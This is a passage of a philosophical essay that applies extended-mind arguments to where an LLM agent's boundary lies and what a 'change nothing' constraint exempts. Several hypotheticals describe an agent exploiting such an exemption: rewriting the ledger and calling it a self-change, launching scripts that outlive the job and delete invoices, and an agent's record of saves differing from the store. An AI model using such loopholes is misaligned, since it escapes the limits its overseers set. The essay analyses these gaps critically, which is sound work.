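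Khan and Lipizzi conclude that speed makes a store eligible to be part of the agent, but that it becomes part only when the scaffold routinely consults it, as the code that checked for repeated alerts did. They do not claim that the trip planner's store was part of the agent, although it was fast. On this view, the developer who writes the scaffold largely decides where the agent ends.

Endorsement is harder to measure, because a model may weigh what it reads without writing down any doubts. One test is to corrupt the store. Mainen shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, and with 500 entries GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, so the agent was clearly relying on the index. But the share of content an agent uses unchecked doesn't show whether it should have checked. This measure also doesn't work when two trusted sources conflict, a problem Otto never has because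 he has only one notebook. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examines conflicts between an agent's memory, which holds a user's preferences, and its skill files, which hold standard procedures. Both are legitimate, but the agent can't automatically endorse both when they conflict, and an agent that always favors the same source is defective, whichever source it favors.

People who build agents also try to prevent automatic endorsement. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says that an agent must weigh where a memory came from, and treat something it observed differently from something an untrusted agent told it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a memory with perfect recall can still be unsafe if nobody has settled its origin or its authority. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically endorse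 a language model's output either, so a person who uses one well is consulting it rather than extending their mind with it.

Suppose a do-nothing constraint exempts changes to an agent's own parts, and something counts as a part if the agent trusts it. Then the more gullible the agent is, the more it may change. A careful agent that checked its notes would have less freedom to write them. This is a strong reason not to use the trust criterion alone to decide what an agent may alter.

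Past endorsement is the easiest criterion to log, since a scaffold can record who wrote each entry. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a system that also keeps untrusted memories away from the model that acts. A second model, which has no tools, reads them, and untrusted content reaches the acting model only after a person, a checking model or both have approved it. The system then treats the content as trusted, but trust there "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". An agent can write or approve a false entry in good faith. Approval by the user also isn't the agent's own endorsement, although it may be worth more to the firm.

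A log of what the agent saved can also differ from what is in the store. In one version of the trip experiment, the memory tool discarded duplicates but reported them to the model as saved. Scores rose for three of the four models and held steady for the fourth. But anyone who wanted to know what the agent had changed would have needed to inspect the store rather than rely on the agent's record of its saves.

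Even perfect scores would not persuade Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who argue that affecting a thinker, however closely, does not make a resource part of the thinker. Khan and Lipizzi concede that no measurement could settle this dispute.

### Degrees of integration

The philosopher Kim Sterelny has a more practical reason to doubt that Otto's notebook is part of Otto. As Clark reports it, notebooks and diaries lie in a "common and often contested" space where other people can tamper with them, so people learn to be on guard when they read them, but not when they use their own memories. Clark replies that people are often not on guard. Stage magic, for example, works because the audience treats the scene in front of it as a stable record that needs no checking. Clark argues that the less someone guards against deception through an outside channel, the more that channel resembles one inside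 the head.

In *Minds: Extended or Scaffolded?* (2010), Sterelny offers an alternative that doesn't need a sharp line between what is in the mind and what is not. Human thinking depends on many supports, from kitchen tools to libraries, which differ in how much people trust them, how closely they fit one individual, and how many people use them. ("Scaffolded" has its ordinary meaning here, not the AI sense of software around a model.) Otto's notebook is an extreme case because he trusts it heavily, it is closely fitted to him, and only he uses it. A public library may be just as trustworthy, but it is shared by many people and not fitted to any one of them.

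The most helpful criterion to add when deciding what is exempt is whether the agent shares the resource with others. The trust and glue criteria describe only how a resource relates to its user, so a store could meet all four while a hundred other people depended on it. A do-nothing constraint exists largely to protect those other people. The accounts agent may trust its plan file and the firm's invoice store equally, but it made the plan file for itself and nobody else reads it. The invoices and their access counters belong to everyone in the office.

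Richard Heersmink's *Dimensions of Integration in Embedded and Extended Cognitive Systems* (2015) uses a longer list. It covers how much information flows between person and object and in which directions, how reliably the person can reach the object, how long the relationship lasts, how much the person trusts the object, how little attention it takes to use, how easy its contents are to interpret, how far the person has tailored it, and how far it has changed the way the person thinks. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the last of these with an example from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. A shopping list replaces the task of recalling what to buy with the easier one of recognising it, rather than enlarging the shopper's memory.

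Heersmink's list separates factors that the four criteria combine. The plan file and the memory note might score equally well on trust and access, but the file matters for an afternoon, while the note may shape the agent's work for months. Heersmink treats integration as a matter of degree and sets no threshold at which an object becomes part of the mind.

An instruction to change nothing eventually requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each change is allowed. A designer using an impact penalty could avoid that decision by penalising changes less the more closely the altered resource is integrated with the agent. But deeply integrated memories also have the most effect on what the agent does later, so this would reduce the penalty most for some of the most consequential changes.

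### What the notes would extend

Otto has a body, and anyone can point to him without mentioning the notebook. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that his real mind is the part he always has with him, which they call the "Naked Mind", and that everything else is an add-on. They grant that the brain and body form a portable package worth studying in its own right, but reply that reliable connection is what matters, and that a notebook can be as reliably connected as parts of the brain are. Both the objection and the reply assume that there is an organism for the notebook to extend.

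With a language model agent, it is much less clear what plays the part of the organism. Chalmers addresses a version of this question in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies the quasi-agent as one of the "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads", rather than as the abstract model or the hardware. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* retells his comparison of such an entity to the shopping cart on Amazon's website, which runs on machines around the world.

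*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the candidates that Chalmers considers and the main difficulties with each. The table adds a fifth candidate, the whole system (the model and its scaffold together). The last column applies each view to the accounts agent, which these philosophers don't discuss.

| Core | Main difficulty | Is the conversation so far inside the core? |
|---|---|---|
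| The model: its architecture and weights | It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones | No |
| A hardware instance: a machine running the model | One conversation can pass through several machines, and one machine can serve many conversations | Only while that machine is processing it |
| A virtual instance: the model as it runs in one conversation | A conversation can switch from one model to another | Yes, until the model changes |
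| A thread: a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before | It joins different models into one individual | Yes |
| The whole system | Developers disagree about what it includes | Yes, and perhaps the notes too |

Chalmers favours the thread as the thing people talk to. He wants that thing to process their words and produce the replies, last through the conversation, be coherent, have the quasi-beliefs it seems to have, and be a single unified system. A thread can last through a conversation because it survives a change of machine or even of model.

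Jonathan Birch rejects all of Chalmers's candidates because, he argues, only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more connects the steps. As a model reads a text, it stores sets of numbers for every position and uses them to predict what comes next. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token (a word or part of a word) draws on 64,000 separate connections to earlier positions, and these carry far more information than the words do. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance to the thread, even for conversations that switch from one model to another.

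If they are right, compaction looks like a serious interruption, because the model loses the numbers it had stored for everything the summary replaces. An accounts agent that rereads its plan file after compaction would then depend on the file much as Otto depends on his notebook, and the agent would have less of an organism for the file to extend.

Some people would identify the core with whatever makes the decisions. Keith Butler used this idea to argue against counting the notebook as part of Otto's mind, since Otto's brain always makes the final decision. Clark answers that most of what is in the brain doesn't make the final decision either, and that leaving out all stored knowledge would reduce a person to a bundle of control processes. The same reasoning counts against treating the model's latest output as the whole agent, but it doesn't show how much of the rest of the system to include.

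Mainen takes the broadest view, that a model with an indexed file system is "a different cognitive system" from the model alone, rather than a model with a tool. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, counts less as part of the agent. Its "Agent Core" contains the reasoning engine, the context, the memory stores and the session state, while running tools and delegating to other agents happen outside it. The boundary is there for security, so that every crossing can be checked. This boundary would put the accounts agent's memory note inside the agent and its script outside. The plan file could be on either side, because it holds the agent's working memory but the agent creates it by writing a file.

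The choice of core matters most for the memory note. If the core is a thread, the agent that writes the note ends with the accounts job, and the sessions that load the note later are different agents that never saw the evidence for it. They may trust the note and have easy access to it, but they fail the fourth criterion, and writing the note is more like leaving a message for a colleague than writing in one's own notebook. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* treats memory as part of an agent's continuing identity, which suggests that all the sessions sharing a memory folder are one agent. The note would then be the agent's own, but copying the folder would turn that agent into two.

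## The coupling-constitution fallacy and the replies to it

Adams and Aizawa open their case against the extended mind in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke at Clark's expense: Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician.

Coupling is causal interaction with a thinker, and constitution is being a part of the thinker. Adams and Aizawa call the step from one to the other the coupling-constitution fallacy. Applied to Otto, the argument they attack goes like this:

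1. Otto always has his notebook with him, uses it a lot and trusts it without checking.
2. The notebook is therefore coupled to Otto.
3. The notebook is therefore part of Otto's memory.

Line 3 follows from line 2 only with a further premise, that anything coupled to a thinker in this way is part of the thinker. Adams and Aizawa reply that someone could carry a rock everywhere, use it a lot and trust it implicitly, and the same reasoning would make the rock part of that person's memory. They also point out that the nerve cells leading into a muscle make it contract but aren't part of the muscle. *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* gives the example of the metal strip in a thermostat, which expands and contracts with the temperature of the room. The strip and the room are closely coupled, but nobody thinks that the strip's expansion extends into the room.

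These examples show that coupling in general is not enough, but they don't rule out the special kind that Clark and Chalmers describe, since a muscle doesn't consult or trust its nerves. Anyone who relies on the missing premise still has to defend it.

### The mark of the cognitive

Adams and Aizawa argue that whether X is part of a thinker depends on "the nature of X, of course", not on its connections to that thinker. They want a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what distinguishes thinking from other processes. They concede that psychology has no established theory of this kind, and propose two conditions of their own.

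One condition is that a process must involve some non-derived content to count as thinking. A white flag means surrender because people have agreed that it does, so its content is derived from that agreement. Adams and Aizawa argue that thoughts don't get their content this way, because nobody can pick out a brain state to assign a meaning to it.

The other condition is that thinking is its own kind of causal process. Human perception and memory follow psychological laws, and Adams and Aizawa see no sign that combinations of brains and tools do. Tools can be made of anything and work on any principle, so a science of brains and tools together would have to cover a "genuine motley". Adams and Aizawa present this as a claim about what the evidence shows, not about what is possible. Clark says that he and Chalmers never claimed that extended minds are common, only that they would exist in circumstances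 that are fairly easy to imagine.

Adams and Aizawa don't discuss language models, so we have to infer how their conditions apply to one. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They said the brain can process language, recognise faces and drive cars because it processes information differently from consumer electronics, including personal computers, but computers can now do all three. Adams and Aizawa could answer that computers do these things differently from the brain. That may be true, but it only distinguishes machines from people and doesn't help to decide which parts of a machine belong to the agent.

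The condition about content has a different problem. The accounts agent's plan file is in English, so its content is derived from the conventions of English. The model also reasons in English, so the sentence "March is checked and April remains" could appear word for word in both the plan file and the model's reasoning, with derived content in both places. If derived content puts the file outside the agent, it puts the written reasoning outside too.

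That leaves the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They are better candidates for non-derived content, since they result from training and nobody agreed on what they mean. But the argument from lack of access doesn't apply to them, because engineers can read and change them all. On this view the agent consists of the weights and the computation, and a strict do-nothing constraint would forbid it even to reason in words.

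One could avoid this result by treating the whole cycle of writing and rereading as a single process. The cycle includes the model's internal numbers, so it could meet the condition. But the model processes the plan file and any invoice from the retrieval store along with its earlier reasoning, so the firm's documents would then meet the condition as well as the agent's notes.

Text in the context does differ from text on disk, because the stored numbers that Beckmann and Butlin emphasise exist only for text the model has read. But this difference only shows what the agent has read recently. Using it to decide what belongs to the agent would make an invoice the agent had just read part of it, while excluding a plan file it had not opened.

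Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, complains more generally that nobody has a satisfactory account of non-derived content. He quotes Adams and Aizawa's admission that it remains unclear "just exactly what objects bear non-derived content". Until someone can say which objects have it, the condition can't settle a disputed case such as an AI agent.

### Clark's reply

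In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answers the joke about the pencil with another, in which a V4 neuron, a cell that a monkey uses for vision, thinks there is a spiral pattern because it is coupled to the monkey. This is just as absurd, since a single neuron doesn't think, but the neuron is still part of the monkey's mind. So the fact that a pencil doesn't think by itself doesn't show that it isn't part of a thinker. Clark says that coupling was never supposed to make the notebook "cognitive". He and Chalmers were asking what kind of coupling makes an object part of a thinking system rather than something the system merely uses.

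Clark makes the same point about content. Even if every thinking system needs some non-derived content, not every part has to have it, just as a conscious being can have unconscious parts. He imagines Martians who are born able to store images of text and read them later. The stored text is as conventional as anything in Otto's notebook, but people would readily accept the Martians' store as part of their minds. Clark thinks only a prejudice in favour of skin and skull prevents people from treating Otto's notebook the same way.

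Clark also argues that his critics need coupling themselves. Even if something has the right nature to be part of a mind, it still has to belong to one mind rather than another, and it is hard to see what could decide this except some kind of coupling. The point applies well to language models, because one server can run the same model for two customers at once, and the two agents have the same nature. A context belongs to the accounts agent because of how the scaffold connects it to the rest of the job.

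The Martian example is less helpful. An agent that can store text and read it later has almost the same ability as the Martians, but their store seems to be part of them largely because it is inside their bodies. A language model agent has no body that could settle whether its store is part of it. Clark's reply therefore answers the pencil objection, but it doesn't show that the trust and glue criteria describe the right kind of coupling.

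### Whether science needs the distinction

In *The alleged coupling-constitution fallacy and the mature sciences*, Ross and Ladyman question the distinction between coupling and constitution, arguing that mature sciences such as physics and economics do not use it. In their view, the thermostat example depends on an everyday picture of things inside containers, and a sentence such as "The expansion and contraction occur inside the strip" can't be translated into physical theory. The blog post *The extended mind and coupling* (2015) connects this to their general view that structures and relations are more fundamental than objects.

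Aizawa (2010), in *This makes no sense in physical theory?*, replies that the strip expands when it gets warmer and the room does not. If that makes no sense under Ross and Ladyman's rules of translation, he suggests checking the rules. He seems to be right about the strip, because anyone can measure what expands. But measurement doesn't settle the case of an agent's note, because two people can agree on every byte that changed on the firm's disk and still disagree about whether the agent or its environment changed.

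Part of the dispute is about the word "constitute". *The Ambiguity of "Constitution"* (2010), a post on the blog The Bounds of Cognition, points out that it has at least two meanings. In one, something constitutes a cognitive process if it is a part, perhaps one of several, that gives rise to the process. Clark claims only this for the notebook. In a later defence, *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, Aizawa says he is targeting arguments that start from the influence of the body or the surroundings on thinking and conclude that these influences are themselves cognitive processes. He grants that most people now recognise the simplest versions as fallacious, but thinks that supporters of extended cognition underestimate how common they still are. His remedy is a plausible theory of what distinguishes cognitive processes from others, which, for an AI agent, brings back the difficulties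 with the mark of the cognitive.

### Rupert's persisting system

The philosopher Robert Rupert offers a rival account, called embedded cognition, on which people depend heavily on outside resources that are not part of their minds. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), he describes someone who wants to speak to a friend in a room where nothing else is alive. The person doesn't need a detailed mental picture of the room, because a quick look for signs of life is enough. The layout of the room makes the task easier without becoming part of the person's mind. Something can also be needed to explain a process without being part of it. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, a historian has to know about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

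Rupert's *What Is a Cognitive System?* (2019) adds an argument from simplicity. Psychologists get consistent results when they study the same organisms with different materials, and the best explanation is that each organism contains at least one integrated thinking system. Anyone who says that Otto and his notebook form a further system still has to include the one inside Otto, along with everything it does with the notebook, so the further system explains nothing new.

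Rupert then gives a test for what belongs to such a system. Its parts persist and work together, in overlapping groups, to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. Other things contribute for a while and drop out. The test uses conditional probabilities, which for two mechanisms A and B have the form

P(A contributes | B contributes)

Rupert's procedure starts with the probability that mechanism A contributes to some kind of behaviour, given that mechanism B does. He would calculate such probabilities for every group of mechanisms and every kind of behaviour, rank them, and find a natural gap between the high ones and the low ones. He would then count how often each mechanism appears above the gap and look for a gap in those counts too. The mechanisms with high counts make up the system. In Rupert's example, four mechanisms that help a person avoid obstacles already produce 50 probabilities.

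A simplified version with invented figures shows how this could work for an agent. Suppose a log covers 100 jobs of many kinds. The model and the scaffold contribute to all of them, the memory folder contributes to 90, and the script that adds up the ledgers contributes to one, which also uses the folder. If we compare only pairs and ignore the differences between kinds of job, we get 12 probabilities. Nine are 0.9 or higher. The other three, the probabilities that the script contributes given that another component does, are about 0.01. The model, the scaffold and the folder each appear in five of the nine high probabilities, and the script appears in three. The folder therefore counts as part of the system and the script does not.

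This is an improvement on trust, because an agent can't gain parts by being gullible. But the result depends on how one counts. A plan file that the agent writes for one job looks like the script, whereas plan files as a class might look like the memory folder. An agent that only checked accounts might also use the firm's invoice store in every job, and the store would then pass the test. Rupert guards against this by requiring a reasonably wide range of behaviour, and says that otherwise "all bets are off". But plenty of agents have only one narrow job, and the test gives no answer for them.

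Rupert's embedded view may be more useful here than his test. Under it, a firm can accept that an agent can't work without its notes and still treat them as outside the agent. Whether the agent may write them then depends on what the firm permits. In *The Extracted Mind*, Loock proposes a third position, that advanced tools can take over a person's skills instead of extending them. The script could be described this way, since it does arithmetic the model would otherwise have to do itself.

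### Changing the part and changing the whole

Without some test of what counts as a part, everything that affects a mind might count as part of it. Gillett and colleagues (2022) describe this worry, which Adams and Aizawa called "cognitive bloat". Kaplan proposes an experimental test that doesn't require a theory of thinking, which he takes from the philosopher of science Carl Craver, who calls it mutual manipulability. The experimenter changes the component and sees whether the whole behaves differently, then changes what the whole is doing and sees whether the component changes.

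Neuroscientists already work like this. In the 1960s, researchers vibrated the skin of monkeys and found brain cells that fired in time with the vibrations. Thirty years later, another team trained monkeys to judge which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of the same type of cell. The monkeys performed as well as before. Vibrating the skin changed how the cells fired, and stimulating the cells changed what the monkeys judged, so the cells are part of the mechanism.

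Background conditions such as gravity fail the test. People reach for objects less accurately when gravity is much stronger or weaker than normal, but reaching doesn't change gravity. A tuna makes small whirlpools with its tail and uses them to swim faster. The whirlpools and the swimming affect each other, so Kaplan counts the whirlpools as part of the tuna's propulsion mechanism even though they are outside its body.

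Kaplan's main example from psychology is an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues, in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen. They kept looking back at the pattern instead of memorising it. When they had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, they took about three times as long. Kaplan concludes that the eye movements are part of the mechanism. He thinks Otto's notebook would pass as well, though only provisionally, because nobody has done the experiment. Changing the address in the notebook would send Otto to a different street, and giving Otto something to remember would lead him to write in it.

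Kaplan doesn't discuss AI agents, but the test is easy to apply to the accounts job.

| Component | Does changing it affect the job? | Does doing the job change it? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan file | Yes, the agent skips accounts marked as checked | Yes | Yes |
| Ledger | Yes, the agent reports different errors | No | No |
| Access counter on an invoice | No | Yes | No |
| Rates held by the outside service | Yes, the converted sums differ | No | No |
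| Log held by the outside service | No | Yes | No |
| Outside service as a whole | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The plan file passes and the ledger fails, as one would hope. But the ledger fails only because the agent obeys the instruction to leave it alone. If the agent started correcting the ledger as it worked, the ledger would pass. A do-nothing constraint that exempted whatever passed this test would therefore protect the ledger only until the agent changed it. Another problem is that the outside service passes as a whole, although its rates and its log each fail. Kaplan also presents the test only as a sufficient condition, so something that fails could still be part of the agent.

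Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, argues that Kaplan commits the coupling-constitution fallacy himself. Being tired makes people sleep, and sleeping makes them less tired, but neither is part of the other. Craver's original criterion avoided the fallacy by also requiring the component to be part of the whole, which Kaplan leaves out. Krickel would restore this requirement, using "part" in a weak sense that covers anything within the space and time the behaviour occupies, so that a mouse's stomach is part of its swimming. This works well enough for a mouse, but an agent whose weights are on a distant server and whose notes are on an office computer doesn't occupy any obvious space.

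Krickel also finds the test too generous. People need their arms to copy a pattern of blocks, so arm movements pass the test, but nobody thinks this shows that the mind extends into the arms. Krickel therefore also requires the component to be "behavior unspecific", meaning roughly that it isn't tied to one kind of behaviour. This is similar in spirit to Rupert's test.

Baumgartner and Wilutzky raise a more basic objection in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* To find out whether one thing causes another, an experimenter changes the first without directly changing the second. This is impossible with a whole and its parts, because the whole can't change unless at least one of its parts changes too. For example, asking people to copy a pattern sets off the copying and the brain activity together. If the test requires such an experiment, nothing passes,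 and thinking has no parts inside the brain or outside it.

The standard can be relaxed to allow experiments that change a whole and its parts together, but then the experimenter has to know in advance what the parts are. Someone who thinks eye movements are part of the copying will say that fixing people's gaze changed the part and the whole at once, while someone who thinks they are only a cause will say that it took away something that helps people copy. Both expect the copying to slow down, so the result can't show which of them is right.

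Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that an experiment can show that something is not a part, but can never show that it is. The choice between treating it as a part and treating it as a cause has to rest on practical virtues, and these favor different answers. Treating it as a part explains why it can't be changed separately from the whole and predicts that it never will be. Treating it as a cause is simpler and probably fits better with established science. None of these virtues addresses what a firm wants to protect when it tells an agent to change nothing, which is also a practical concern.

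Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, have since revised the test. They define a mechanism by what it does, and count something as a part if it lies on the causal path between the start and the end of that activity. If a touch on the head makes a worm back away, the parts are whatever carries the effect of the touch to the movement. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* objects that this reduces constitution to a kind of causation. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* is more favourable to combining the two, and argues that causes can be constituents when the parts of a system continually affect each other.

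If constitution is a kind of causation, the gap between coupling and constitution is narrower than Adams and Aizawa suppose. But this doesn't help locate the boundary of the accounts agent. The path from the firm's request to the finished report runs through the plan file, the script, the ledger and another company's computer. All of them help explain how the job was done, but they can't all be parts of the agent.

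### Markov blankets

Some writers, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston, look for the boundary in patterns of statistical dependence. The usual tool is a Markov blanket. Take a list of variables and call some of them the inside, I. A Markov blanket B is a set of other variables that separates the inside from all the rest, E, so that

P(I | B, E) = P(I | B)

Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at what is outside. For an animal, the blanket is roughly its senses and muscles, because the world affects the brain through the senses and the brain affects the world through the muscles.

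The accounts agent has several blankets. If the inside is the model's computation during one call, the blanket is the prompt and the output, since the contents of the firm's disk affect the computation only through the prompt. If the inside also includes the agent's folder, the blanket is the traffic between the agent and everything beyond the folder. A blanket around the whole office computer would consist of its network traffic, keyboard and screen. The equation can hold for all three, so it can't show which one encloses the agent.

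A common objection to Markov blankets is that the modeller's choice of variables decides where the boundary falls. Suppose the bookkeeper sometimes edits the agent's notes directly. If the modeller leaves out the bookkeeper, and the edits are unrelated to any of the other variables, the agent's own traffic is a blanket that separates its folder from the rest. Adding the bookkeeper to the model changes nothing on the computer, but the traffic is then no longer a blanket, because the bookkeeper affects the notes by another route. Once somebody has decided what to count as the agent, a Markov blanket can still help an auditor find the routes by which the agent and its surroundings affect each other.

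### From reliance to exemption

A developer might defend an agent's freedom to save notes by arguing that the agent relies on its memory folder, so the folder is part of the agent, and saving a note therefore changes nothing outside the agent. Inferring that the folder is part of the agent because the agent relies on it is the coupling-constitution fallacy. One can reject this argument without accepting Adams and Aizawa's mark of the cognitive, since Clark also thinks that reliance alone doesn't make something part of a thinker.

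The folder may still be part of the agent, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The developer may also have better reasons for the exemption, such as that nobody else uses the folder or that the firm has agreed to the notes. But the agent's reliance on a store does not show that writing to it is an internal change. The accounts agent relies on the ledger more than on any of its notes, since without the ledger it would have nothing to check. If reliance were enough, the agent could rewrite the ledger and claim to have changed only itself.

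## Why being part of the agent does not settle what it has done

Suppose the developer finds a better argument, and the memory folder is part of the agent. Saving a note is then something the agent does to itself, and the do-nothing constraint doesn't cover it. But if the agent later acts on the note and emails the firm's customers about their refunds, the email is still an external effect, just as a punch is an external effect even though the fist is part of the person.

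The exemption question is about changes to a component, and the attribution question is about changes the component causes. Counting the component as part of the agent excuses only changes to the component itself. It may make the changes it causes elsewhere harder to disown, because people have more trouble disowning what their hands do than what their tools do. Most of the relevant philosophy is about people, so its applications to the accounts job below are inferences.

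### One boundary for both questions

It would be simpler to use one line to decide both what is part of the agent and what the agent has done. The agent could alter anything inside the line, and anything that came out of it would count as something the agent did. Changing something outside the line would count against the agent, but anything that thing then did would not. One advantage is that a developer couldn't claim the memory folder as part of the agent when the agent writes to it, then call it a separate product when a note in it causes damage.

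Suppose that after the agent in the accounts job has sent its report, its script is still running and deletes some old invoices. If the line around the agent includes the script, the deletion is rightly attributed to the agent. But rewriting the script or making more like it then counts as the agent changing itself, which is exempt, so the agent can expand what it is allowed to alter by starting more programs. If the line leaves the script out, writing it was an external effect, but the deletion isn't attributed to the agent. A firm that had allowed the script would then have no grounds for complaint, and an agent could do whatever it liked by writing a program to do it.

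The two questions also come apart for people, in both directions.

| | Its effects are the person's doing | Its effects are not the person's doing |
|---|---|---|
| **Part of the person** | A fist that lands a punch | Lungs, when a sneeze wakes a baby |
| **Not part of the person** | A stone the person throws | A stone somebody else throws |

The script is like the thrown stone. The transcript that the scaffold saves, regardless of what the model does, is more like the sneeze. If the scaffold is part of the agent and its transcripts fill a shared disk, part of the agent has had an external effect, but it would be odd to say that the agent filled the disk.

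The single-line view is right that a developer who counts a component as part of the agent should accept that the agent is responsible for what it does with that component. But an agent can also be responsible for what it does with things that are not part of it, so its responsibility for how it uses something doesn't show that the thing is part of it.

### The model's basic action

The theory of action may offer a natural line, drawn around what an agent does directly. People do most things by doing something else. They light a room by flipping a switch, and flip the switch by moving a finger, but they don't usually move the finger by doing anything else. Philosophers call an action like moving the finger a basic action. Donald Davidson argued in his essay *Agency* (1971) that all our basic actions are movements of our bodies. On his view, we never do more than move our bodies, and "the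 rest is up to nature" (quoted in McGinn, *Action and Trying*).

A language model has no body to move. Its closest equivalent to a basic action is emitting text, because it runs commands, starts helpers and sends queries only by producing text that the scaffold acts on. On a crude reading of Davidson, then, the accounts agent only ever writes, and it would automatically satisfy any do-nothing constraint, since text alone doesn't alter a ledger.

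Davidson held that moving the finger, flipping the switch and lighting the room are a single action under three descriptions. The effects are not further actions, but they supply true descriptions of that one action. Joel Feinberg had named this the accordion effect, because a speaker can squeeze an action down to a bare movement or stretch it out to include the consequences. In the same way, the accounts agent might have emitted a line of text, run a command, started a script, filled the disk and stopped the bookkeeper from saving her work. All five descriptions can be true of the agent whether or not the script is part of it.

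Feinberg may have been more interested in finding the causal claims in sentences about actions than in extending actions to include their effects. Finding those claims is also useful to an auditor. "The agent filled the disk" breaks down into something the agent did and a causal chain from that act to the full disk, and the auditor can check each link.

For Davidson, an action must also be intentional under some description. Someone who deliberately spills a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, has spilled the coffee, because they meant to spill what was in the cup. Likewise, an agent that deletes the only copy of some login credentials, mistaking the file for rubbish, has deleted the credentials. People disagree about whether a model intends anything, but Chalmers's quasi-desires would probably be enough here.

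McGinn objects that Davidson credits us with doing too much. A paralysed person may try to move an arm and find that it won't move, and the body is as much a part of nature as a weight that is too heavy to lift. Strictly, he suggests, we only ever try. An agent is in a similar position when the scaffold blocks a command that the agent has no permission to run. If the accounts agent tries to delete the ledger and the file is locked, it has kept to the do-nothing constraint only by luck, and the firm would still want to know about the attempt. Asking what the agent did, or tried to do, can therefore reveal something important even when there is no external effect.

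A passage on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2011) defends the opposite view. It holds that hammering, skiing and writing are themselves bodily movements that extend beyond the body, so to hammer is not to make a bodily movement that causes a hammer to move. This is closer to how people talk about agents, since users say that an agent edited a file, not that it emitted text which led to an edit. The view makes the file part of the action but not part of the agent, just as skiing doesn't make the snow part of the skier. Both theories therefore allow that an agent's actions can extend past its boundary, though they disagree about almost everything else.

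How far a person's actions reach is less clear when someone else's decision intervenes. Capps describes a limit in criminal law called the Doctrine of Intervening Causes. Roughly, people have not committed a crime if the result came about through another agent's voluntary act. Courts can still convict them as accomplices, but they do so by treating them as guilty of the other person's crime. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré defended a related principle about causing other people's voluntary actions, and Feinberg criticised it.

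This limit has an exception that matters for helper agents. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, notes that we say Queen Elizabeth I killed Mary Queen of Scots, although someone else wielded the axe. Woollard's explanation is that the executioner's will was not independent enough, because he killed Mary on Elizabeth's orders. A helper agent that follows its prompt is much more like the executioner than like an independent accomplice.

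### Changes that would have happened anyway

The definition of an external effect relies on a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had stayed inactive. Moral philosophers have tried similar comparisons to distinguish doing harm from merely allowing it, and many of them think doing harm is harder to justify. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* reviews these attempts, two of which use baselines that closely match the absent and idle agents used in impact penalties. Shelly Kagan's test is whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. One of Jonathan Bennett's tests is whether the harm would have come about anyway if the agent had been present but briefly unable to do anything.

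The tests can give different results. In an example from Kagan, who used such cases to attack the distinction between doing and allowing harm, a king's younger son squanders his inheritance and starves when his elder brother refuses to feed him. The elder brother has merely allowed this, and Bennett's test gives that result. But if the elder brother had never existed, the younger one would have inherited the throne, so Kagan's test counts the elder brother as having done the harm. The accounts agent could be in the elder brother's position. If the bookkeeper skips her monthly check because the firm now has an agent, some errors she would have caught may survive because the agent is there, even though nothing it did caused them.

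Both tests give the wrong answer in Frances Howard-Snyder's example of two assassins. Sassan shoots Victor while Baxter watches from across the street, ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died anyway, so the tests imply that Sassan merely allowed his death, when Sassan plainly killed him. Woollard traces the mistake to what she calls the difference assumption, that people who do or allow harm must make the difference to whether it occurs.

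The inaction baseline has the same assumption built in. It gave no penalty to the robot that rescued a vase and then threw it away, but the robot still broke the vase. Suppose the accounts agent deletes a temporary file a minute before the firm's nightly clean-up would have deleted it. By morning the disk is as it would have been anyway, but the agent has still deleted a file that wasn't its own.

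Woollard suggests applying the test to the agent's behaviour instead of the harm. If Sassan had not existed, it would not be true that Sassan pulled the trigger, so pulling it was an action. Failing to stop Baxter would not be an action, because someone who doesn't exist also fails to stop him. For an AI agent, an auditor could ask whether a given command would have run without the agent. The auditor could check this with a log of the agent's commands, but not by comparing the disk with a copy the agent never touched.

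### Whose barrier it is

These tests are hardest to apply when someone removes a protection. In Woollard's example, Bob has a snake bite and will die unless he drives to hospital. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car stands in its path. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard says that Bob has merely allowed the harm if the car is Bob's, but has done it if the car is Victor's, even though he moves his hands and feet in exactly the same way in both cases.

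Her explanation starts from Philippa Foot's idea that a harm results from a particular sequence. Some facts are part of that sequence, and others are only background conditions. Positive facts, such as that the boulder rolled down the hill, are suited to be part of the sequence, while negative facts, such as that no wall stood in the way, are normally background. An agent does harm if a fact about its behaviour is part of the sequence, and merely allows harm if every relevant fact about its behaviour is background.

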